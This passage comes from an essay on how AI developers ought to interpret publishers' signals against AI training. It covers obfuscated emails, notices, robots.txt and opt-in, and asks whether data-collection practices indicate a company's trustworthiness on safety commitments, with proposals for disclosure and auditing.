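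In *Are Publicly Available (Personal) Data 'up for grabs'?*, Orrù reports several criticisms of the theory, including that it seems to derive what people ought to do from what they already do, resists legitimate changes in norms, and assumes that people agree on the norms. The last criticism is serious for AI training because publishers and developers disagree about the norms.

Nissenbaum accepts that many new flows of information, such as online search, have been improvements. She would judge a new flow by comparing it with the old one on the interests of those affected, wider values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. The comparison could well favour training on a public essay on education, since the teacher published it to spread her ideas. It is hard to see how the comparison could favour training on the pupil's personal details.

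### Four positions

These theories support different answers to the practical question, and people in the debate over AI training have defended versions of all four.

The first position is that only formal signals count. Project DISCO, a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, argues that the European Commission should rely on consensus standards bodies such as the IETF instead of choosing standards itself. The law firm Garrigues, where González Otero works, likewise doubts that refusals in prose can work at scale. The best argument for this position is that it is fair to both sides. With a published syntax, publishers know what to write, developers know what to obey, and outsiders can check who broke the rule. Without one, developers have to guess what publishers want and may choose the interpretation that suits them.

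A second group would count any reasonable evidence of unwillingness as refusal. Dougherty's principle gives this view its best philosophical support. Lee and colleagues come close to it in their study of CommonPool, because they treat copying against a site's written terms as copying without consent. The French data protection authority also expects developers to take terms of use into account. People usually express their wishes in ordinary language, and others are expected to notice. A guest who finds a handwritten "please don't" on a door can't complain that the host should have used a standard form. AI companies have even less excuse, as the Hamburg Regional Court suggested, because they build software that can interpret ordinary language.

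Others think no signal is necessary, because developers should get permission before they train. Newton-Rex argues for this on behalf of creators. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) argues that even personal data people shared voluntarily needs a new legal basis before anyone uses it for AI training. The philosopher Thomas Ploug, whose proposal Orrù discusses, wants people to have a right not to be profiled by AI from public data unless they consent. Developers know about the planned use and profit from it, so it seems fair that they should have to ask. This rule would protect a teacher who has never heard of AI crawlers as much as a newspaper with lawyers.

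The fourth position is that anyone may use a public page, whatever signals it carries. The digital rights group EFF supports a right to scrape websites and believes that collecting training data this way is lawful. In a guide written when Google's chatbot was called Bard, EFF separated the question of whether scraping should be illegal from whether it is "rude, gauche, or unpleasant". Researchers have long used scraped pages to study censorship and malware. If publishers could end this right by objecting, those with the most to hide could stop journalists and researchers from examining what they publish.

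EFF supports preference signals and hoped that more AI companies would honour them, but in its view a developer who ignores a publisher's request is being impolite but doesn't violate the publisher's rights. EFF doesn't use the signals on its own site because it wants its information to spread, including through chatbots.

| | Disguised address | Paywall | Plain "do not train" notice | Old wildcard block |
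|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only formal signals count | No refusal | A barrier to respect, but no statement about training | No refusal until software can reliably act on it | Refuses crawling, not training |
| Any reasonable evidence counts | Refuses harvesting of the address | Strong evidence against unpaid use | Refusal | Some evidence against training |
| Training requires opt-in | No permission | Paying to read isn't permission to train | No permission, with or without the notice | No permission |
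| Public pages are free to use | Essay free to use | Not a public page | Free to use, though perhaps rude | Free to use, though perhaps rude |

The disguised address doesn't determine what happens to the essay under any of the four. Only someone who accepted very weak evidence of refusal would leave the essay out because of it.

The positions are also closer on paywalls than their starting points suggest, since none gives a developer a good reason to break through one. Even the fourth position covers only public pages. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that the exemption for "publicly available" information in California's privacy law is similarly limited, leaving out anything a person shared with a restricted audience. The positions differ over a developer who pays for access. Someone who accepts only formal signals could let that developer train on the archive if the terms don't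 forbid it, but under opt-in the developer would still have to ask.

The two sides disagree most sharply over plain-language notices. Suppose a teacher adds the sentence "Please do not use my essays to train AI" to her homepage. Her wishes are clear. A developer who ignores the notice must argue either that reading such sentences is too expensive or unreliable, or that her wishes aren't binding. Improvements in language models weaken the first argument but not the second, which doesn't depend on technology.

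The wildcard block is a formal signal, but it isn't about training, so it doesn't affect the new policy token. The ambiguity about the owner's reasons often has no practical effect, because a crawler that obeys the block never gets the page. It matters when a developer finds a copy elsewhere, such as in someone else's archive. A developer who relies on reasonable evidence would then look for clues to the owner's reasons, while one who insists on formal signals would use the copy.

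### How much a disguise tells a developer

A disguised email address is a weak clue that a publisher objects to AI training, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 publishers object. Suppose also that 30% of the objectors (120) disguise their address, perhaps because they are a little more wary of machines in general, and that 20% of the others (120) do too. Finally, suppose that 30% of the objectors (120) use a formal tag against training, along with 1% of the others (6), who added it by mistake or got it from a template.

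| Signal | Objectors who use it | Others who use it | Chance of objection with it | Chance of objection without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised address | 120 | 120 | 50% | 37% |
| Formal tag | 120 | 6 | 95% | 32% |

Before looking at a page, a developer should estimate a 40% chance that its publisher objects. Finding a disguised address raises this to 50%, since 120 of the 240 publishers who disguise their address object. Finding none lowers it to about 37%, because 280 of the remaining 760 publishers object. Finding the tag raises the chance from 40% to about 95%, since 120 of the 126 publishers who use it object. The same number of objectors use each signal, but far fewer publishers who don't object use the tag.

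Suppose the developer excludes every page where the chance of objection is above some threshold. At a threshold of 60%, it keeps pages both with and without disguised addresses, and at 30% it excludes both. The disguise changes the decision only if the threshold lies between 37% and 50%. Otherwise, the developer's default determines whether it keeps or excludes both kinds of page.

The threshold should depend on how bad each mistake is. A developer that sets it at 50% considers using an objector's page and losing a willing publisher's page equally bad. One that sets it at 37% considers using the objector's page about 1.7 times as bad (63 divided by 37). The disguise is therefore useful only to a developer whose judgement falls in this narrow range. The formal tag would make a difference at any threshold between 32% and 95%.

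Leaving out all the disguised pages would also be a poor way to protect objectors. The developer would exclude 120 willing publishers along with 120 unwilling ones, and the other 280 objectors' pages would stay in the dataset.

Different figures could make the disguise more informative. If only 5% of the people who don't mind training disguised their addresses, the chance that someone with a disguised address objects would rise to 80%. But nobody seems to have measured the real figures. Software and page templates add many disguises without anyone thinking about AI, so even the assumed gap between 30% and 20% could be too large.

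An informal signal can be good evidence that a publisher objects to training. Suppose 20 of the 400 objectors publish a plain sentence against training, and one of the other 600 publishers has such a sentence by accident. Then 20 of the 21 publishers with the sentence object, or about 95%, which is the same share as for the tag. The sentence is harder for a machine to read than the tag.

### Who should bear the cost of silence

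Weak signals rarely change the decision, so most disagreement about them is about what developers should do when there is no signal. Someone who wants a developer to leave out the teacher's essay because of her "[at]" would probably want it left out even without the "[at]".

One argument for caution is that wrongful use is harder to correct than wrongful exclusion. A developer can add a wrongly excluded page to its next dataset, but it can't easily remove a page's influence from a model it has already trained. If this makes wrongful use, say, three times as bad as wrongful exclusion, the threshold for excluding a page falls to 25%. Every page in the example then exceeds the threshold, except those whose owners gave permission. The argument therefore supports requiring opt-in, rather than just reading disguised addresses as refusals.

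Developers can reply that one essay makes almost no difference to a model, so training on it does its author almost no harm. This is a reason to require a clearer signal before treating it as refusal, perhaps so clear that no ambiguous signal counts. But a developer also loses little by leaving out a page that contributes so little. Wrongly using or wrongly excluding a single page is therefore a small mistake, and the harm only becomes serious when a rule applies to millions of pages.

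Reading refusal into too many pages would harm some users of web data. EFF warns that blocking Common Crawl removes a site from all of the project's future datasets, many of which have nothing to do with AI. If developers and archives treated every disguised address as an objection to copying, historians could lose a large share of the personal web.

Much of that loss is avoidable, because a developer can leave a page out of training while an archive keeps it. The archive only has to record the objection and pass it on. Insisting on formal signals also doesn't by itself protect research. EFF's example involves a formal signal, and a robots.txt rule against Common Crawl's crawler keeps pages from historians as well as AI companies.

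Small languages have less text to spare. Suppose a language has only 1,000 active websites, with the same proportions as in the example. A rule excluding sites with disguised addresses would remove 240 of them, even though half of those sites' owners wouldn't mind being included. English could lose the same share and still have more text than most developers can use. But with so few sites, developers could write to each of the 240 owners and ask, which they can't do for English. This is roughly what Dougherty's principle recommends.

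If developers miss refusals, the burden falls on people who object but don't know how to say so in the approved way. CCIA argues in its briefing *AI and Copyright* (2025) that opting out with existing tools costs rightsholders a negligible amount. That may be true of typing a few lines into a file, but rightsholders also have to find out that the file exists, choose the right lines and keep them current. When OpenAI announced its support for the policy token, it said that a shared signal would reduce this work.

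Even publishers who want to follow the law may not know what it requires. *A Thousand Times No* (2025) finds that people still dispute what "expressly" means in the EU's opt-out provision, who the rightsholders are and what counts as an appropriate way to object. A widely supported token would make CCIA's claim more accurate for people who control their own sites, but it wouldn't help an artist whose host won't let her edit robots.txt.

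Opt-in would spare these people the work, but it also has practical problems. Orrù asks how anyone could know whether people agreed to a particular reuse when they published something years earlier. She also notes that one person's consent can expose others, as when someone shares genetic data that reveals facts about relatives. Similarly, the teacher could agree to training on an essay that describes her former pupil. Orrù concludes that institutions should regulate how data moves instead of leaving individuals to defend themselves.

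Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue more broadly in *Disconsents* that American law increasingly relies on consent, even as unequal power and information make consent less meaningful. Under opt-in, a large blogging platform could put permission for AI training in its terms of service and collect millions of agreements that hardly anyone had read. The teacher's click on "I agree" would be a formal signal that any machine can record, but it would be weaker evidence of her wishes than a handwritten note on her homepage.

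## Data collection as evidence about an AI developer's trustworthiness

A developer who finds a note like that on the teacher's homepage can ignore it, and she will probably never know. Some people think that what a developer does in this position shows whether it can be trusted on more serious matters. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Respecting a refusal costs a developer training data.
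2. Publishers can rarely force a developer to respect one, especially in the United States.
3. A developer who respects refusals anyway probably takes other people's wishes, or its own promises, seriously.
4. Many safety commitments, such as a promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, are also costly to keep and hard to enforce.
5. How a developer treats refusals is therefore evidence of how it will treat its safety commitments.

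People tend to assume, more than argue, that how an AI developer collects data is evidence of its trustworthiness. VentureBeat (2024) guessed that OpenAI would offer an opt-out tool for free because it wanted to "position itself as an ethical actor". A blog post, *your opt innie wants to talk to your opt outtie* (2025), predicted that smaller, "good" AI companies may comply with opt-outs but that "big ones surely won't".

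The same post gives a reason to doubt step 3. It recommends opt-outs because companies that ignore them may lose major lawsuits, and most corporate lawyers are cautious. A company that complies to avoid a lawsuit may not care about anyone's wishes. This doubt matters most in Europe, where a robots.txt rule can have legal force.

Publishers can also see crawlers in their server logs, so a company that cares only about its reputation has a reason to obey robots.txt. Suppose that 100 out of 200 developers are reliable, meaning that they keep their promises when nobody is checking, and that 95 of the reliable developers and 80 of the unreliable ones obey the file. Seeing a developer obey then raises the chance that it is reliable from 50% to only 54% (95 out of 175). Seeing one disobey lowers the chance to 20% (5 out of 25). These figures are invented, but most of the AI crawlers in the academic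 test obeyed the file, so obedience probably doesn't distinguish reliable developers from unreliable ones very well.

Ambiguous signals are even less useful for telling trustworthy developers from untrustworthy ones. An honest developer could train on the teacher's essay because it assumes the "[at]" in her email address is there to prevent spam. It would have no such excuse for ignoring a sentence that says "Please do not use my essays to train AI".

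ScrapingBee found that Reuters' robots.txt file in July 2026 allowed 86 named bots and barred all others, including GPTBot. The file named Applebot but not Applebot-Extended, which publishers block to opt out of AI training by Apple. The parsers that ScrapingBee tested still treated Applebot-Extended as allowed, though Reuters probably didn't mean to make an exception for Apple. How a company handles an oversight like this would be better evidence of its trustworthiness than whether it obeys an explicit rule, but outsiders can't normally see what it decides.

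### Character, public trust and habit

The argument is about a company's character, but people also claim that a company's data practices affect public trust and shape its staff's habits. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

A company's leadership, incentives and willingness to drop promises that have become inconvenient could affect both how it collects data and how it handles safety, even though a company doesn't have a character in the way a person does. The best evidence of a link would be a record of the company's promises in both areas and whether it kept them.

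Surveys could test whether data practices affect public trust, but the artists who wanted to block AI crawlers weren't asked whether they trusted the companies' safety work. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) describes an immediate social media backlash to the announcement of OpenAI's opt-out tool, with one musician complaining that the offer ignored past scraping. VentureBeat also doubted that creators would trust a tool from OpenAI. Past scraping seems to have made some creators suspicious, but these reactions don't show what the public thinks. A researcher could tell some participants that a company had ignored opt-outs and others that it had honoured them, then ask both groups how much they trusted its safety tests. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

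Outsiders can't easily test the claim that engineers who get used to working around publishers' refusals will also work around safety rules. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI reconfigured its crawler to ignore robots.txt, which would be direct evidence of a bad habit, but the judge never decided whether the allegation was true. Habits can also change, as when Anthropic switched from pirated books to printed ones it had bought.

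### OpenAI's Media Manager

OpenAI announced the tool, called Media Manager, in May 2024. It would let creators tell the company which works they owned and whether it could train on them. That August, OpenAI (2024) explained the plan in a paper for the engineers' workshop on AI opt-outs. The company called robots.txt "an incomplete solution", because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears and other people repost it. Media Manager would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work and exclude it from training. If it had worked on text, it could have found the teacher's essay even on somebody else's site.

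OpenAI's stated goal was to have Media Manager in place "by 2025". In January 2025, PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025) reported that the tool hadn't appeared and that OpenAI had stopped mentioning it. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", and who couldn't remember anyone working on it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the tool since, and didn't mention it when announcing its support for the policy token in October 2026.

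In OpenAI's defence, it had described a goal rather than made a firm promise, and it said from the start that the tool would need cutting-edge research. "By 2025" could also have meant any time that year, as VentureBeat understood it, but that deadline has passed too. If the former employee's account is right, it is less likely that the research simply proved too hard. I think the silence reflects worse on OpenAI's trustworthiness than the delay does, because a company that finds a goal too difficult can say so.

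Newton-Rex objected to the tool itself. He told TechCrunch that most creators would "never even hear about it" and that people would still use it to defend training on their work.

The policy token helps people who can edit robots.txt, which is a much easier task than Media Manager's intended one of helping people who can't. OpenAI said its support for the token strengthened its "continued participation" in the IETF's discussions, but Cooper describes the company's contributions to them as minimal.

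OpenAI has a better record with GPTBot, which obeyed robots.txt in the academic test. That promise took little effort to keep, and outsiders could check it. The goal that OpenAI missed was more demanding and harder for outsiders to measure, as many safety commitments are.

### Published policies and later disclosures

A crawler policy can change after publishers have relied on it. OpenAI, for example, used to say that ChatGPT-User honoured robots.txt and now says the file may not apply to it. A company that announces a new policy isn't lying, but publishers have to keep checking every AI company for changes. Participants at the workshop complained about this burden, according to the IETF report on the workshop.

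Reddit's 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic, which Digital Content Next reported, also alleges a gap between a company's statements and its conduct. According to Reddit, Anthropic's bots kept visiting its site after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes Reddit's claims.

A company's crawler can obey every robots.txt file it encounters while employees collect data in other ways that the crawler policy doesn't cover. The lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta revealed pirated books that the public would not have learned about from any crawler policy.

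### Bought and second-hand data

Developers can also buy pages from a scraping company or take them from a shared archive. Critics who called the policy token "window dressing" had this practice in mind. OpenAI describes its support for the token as voluntary and says its existing crawler controls will "continue to apply and be respected". It doesn't say whether it will check for the token in data that others collected.

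AI companies may have some influence over Common Crawl, the largest archive. Playwire's *Common Crawl is an AI training pipeline* cites a letter from American publishers who calculated from the foundation's tax filings that donors with close ties to generative AI companies or data brokers gave over 60% of its donations in 2024. More than half of that money came from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Schmidt Foundation. The publishers are in a dispute with Common Crawl, and donors don't necessarily control what they fund. But donors who give this much could reasonably ask the foundation to include publishers' refusals with the pages it distributes.

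A developer collecting images can miss a refusal without disobeying any instruction its software read. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that software working from a dataset's list of links downloads each image directly from the server where it is stored, without loading the web page around it. The software therefore won't detect a "noai" tag that an artist put in the page's code.

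A developer who buys data can ask vendors about refusals. Kessler suggests asking whether their software reads the policy token, and whether they can say if they fetched each page for a live answer, a cached index or a training dataset. A vendor's assurance that it respects robots.txt isn't enough, because a crawler can follow a site's crawling rules without checking for the token.

A developer that never asks its data vendors how they collected their data can truthfully say it knows of no violations, so I would learn more about a company from its vendor contracts than from its crawler's behaviour. Asking costs money, may mean losing data, and earns the company little credit because the contracts are usually private.

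### Meta's business terms

Meta tried to get permission in advance through its terms for business customers. It planned to introduce new terms on 30 October 2026, but they never took effect.

*Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces the original wording in full. Under that wording, any business using Meta's products would have authorised Meta to crawl websites "associated with your products or services" and use whatever it found there to "train" its products. The terms also covered pages that businesses or ordinary users made available through Meta's services. According to News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), continuing to use Meta's products would have counted as acceptance, and a business that objected would have had to stop using them commercially. The Alliance, which represents American publishers, also worried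 that a clause letting Meta create "test credentials" could allow it to register its own accounts and get past registration walls.

Suppose the teacher promoted her essays through a Facebook business page. She could have barred Meta's crawler in robots.txt and still have authorised it by keeping the page. Even if she had never used Facebook, a reader who posted a link to her essay there might have made the essay subject to the terms. Rijo notes that the text didn't explain how a business could give permission for a site it doesn't run.

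Meta spokesman Andy Stone called reports that the company could scrape news sites under these terms "false". Meta said it only wanted to read product details from shopping sites. But the terms didn't define "associated with your products", so the phrase could also cover journalism, which is a newspaper's product.

On 16 October, a day after the first report, Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the use of the content to its "advertising and business products". The Alliance replied that this changed little, because Meta could still use articles to "develop" those products, which it hadn't defined. Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* that Meta then moved the start date to 20 November and promised to consult publishers. On 5 November it paused the changes indefinitely, saying it wanted to take its time "to get this right". By then, courts in Norway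 and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions against the terms.

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), is investigating whether Meta has a dominant position and is abusing it by imposing unfair terms. It hasn't decided whether Meta broke the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*, quotes Meta's reply that it welcomes "the opportunity to explain our approach". Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*, reports that the investigation also covers Meta's current terms and that the regulator will gather evidence until January 2027.

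The pause didn't end all of Meta's crawling rights. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that the advertising terms still in force let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026) explains that Meta's general terms for businesses, which date from March 2024, have no crawling clause. The new terms would therefore have let Meta crawl the sites of every business with a Facebook page, not just advertisers' sites.

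Meta didn't break a promise here, and it published the wording in advance. Its training crawler also obeyed robots.txt in the academic test. But Meta says it strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences about their content, which is hard to reconcile with terms that treat keeping a Facebook page as permission to crawl. Meta backed down only after publishers, politicians and regulators objected, so this is better evidence that outside pressure works than that the company restrains itself.

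### Reasons to doubt the inference

A developer may honestly believe that it doesn't need permission. OpenAI argued in its 2024 paper that models should learn from as many languages, cultures and subjects as possible so they can help more people. On the day it announced its support for the policy token, it published a post called "Fair use benefits everyone". Two American judges have ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. A developer who says openly that it will train on public pages, and then does so, has kept its word even if the teacher objects. Breaking a promise is therefore much stronger evidence of untrustworthiness than declining to make one. Disguising a crawler as an ordinary browser also weakens a claim of good faith, because a developer who believes its crawling is lawful has little reason to hide it.

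Competition is another possible excuse for ignoring refusals, since a company that leaves out refused pages may fall behind a rival that uses them. The Apertus developers lost only a modest share of their text, but a company whose best sources are newspapers could lose more of its most valuable text. Competition makes ignoring refusals easier to forgive, but it also supports the prediction about safety, because the same rivals put pressure on a company to shorten its safety tests. A company that gives way over data may give way over testing too. A joint commitment such as the policy token reduces this pressure, because four competitors have agreed to accept the same loss.

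The most serious objection is that data practices may predict little about safety practices. Different teams usually handle the two. A dangerous failure could also ruin the company and harm its own staff, while ignoring the teacher's note would have almost no consequences for it. Even a selfish company might therefore take safety seriously.

The EU's Code of Practice includes both copyright and safety commitments, so it is a small test of whether developers' attitudes to data and safety go together. The four companies behind the policy token signed all of it and Meta signed none, which fits that idea, but xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is also much easier than complying, and there are so few leading developers that even a clear pattern could be a coincidence.

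I would treat a clearly broken promise about data as some evidence about whether a company will keep its safety promises, and a good record of following robots.txt as very weak evidence. A developer's decision to use an essay that appears beside a disguised email address is hardly evidence at all.

### What an outsider could check

CDT, an American digital rights group, told the engineers' workshop that opt-outs can be effective if they are standardised and "if there are mechanisms for accountability". But AI companies disclose too little for outsiders to hold them to account. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of these companies, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The training data summaries that the EU requires leave out most small sites.

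Better disclosure could take several forms:

| What the developer provides | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Its crawlers' names and network addresses | Whether a visit really came from that company | Bought and archived copies |
| A full list of domains, with collection dates | Whether the developer used a site after its owner objected | Copies on other sites |
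| A search tool for the training text | Whether a particular essay is there, including reposts | Any data the tool leaves out |
| A record for each page of its source, its date and any refusal found | Whether the developer looked for a refusal and followed it | Whether the record is accurate |
| Access for an independent auditor | Whether the records match the data | Data that the developer didn't show the auditor |

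A search tool would be the most useful to the teacher, because she could paste in a sentence from her essay. A developer might object that the tool would reveal its sources to competitors or let people extract other authors' text. The developer could reduce both risks by having the tool answer only yes or no and limiting the number of searches.

An auditor could check the developer's overall conduct by taking a random sample of its training documents. If a share *p* of the documents came from publishers who had refused, the chance of finding at least one such document in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1% and *n* at 3,000, the chance is about 95%, so an auditor who found none in a sample that size could be fairly confident that the share was below 0.1%.

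But 0.1% of a dataset like Olmo 3's, which has 9.7 billion web documents, is still 9.7 million. A clean result would be reassuring about the developer, but the teacher would learn nothing about her essay. The auditor could come closer to answering her question by picking 3,000 sites that had refused before the developer collected its data and searching the dataset for each one.

A dishonest developer could show the auditor a cleaned-up copy of its data. Requiring developers to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the entire dataset, before training starts would make this harder. If anyone changed the data afterwards, the code would no longer match. The hash wouldn't prove that the model was trained only on that dataset, so the auditor would also need the records of the training run.

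Auditing informal signals takes more judgement, because the auditor first has to know how the developer interprets them. If a developer says it masks disguised email addresses but keeps the rest of the page, an auditor can search the finished dataset for addresses written with "[at]" and count how many the developer missed.
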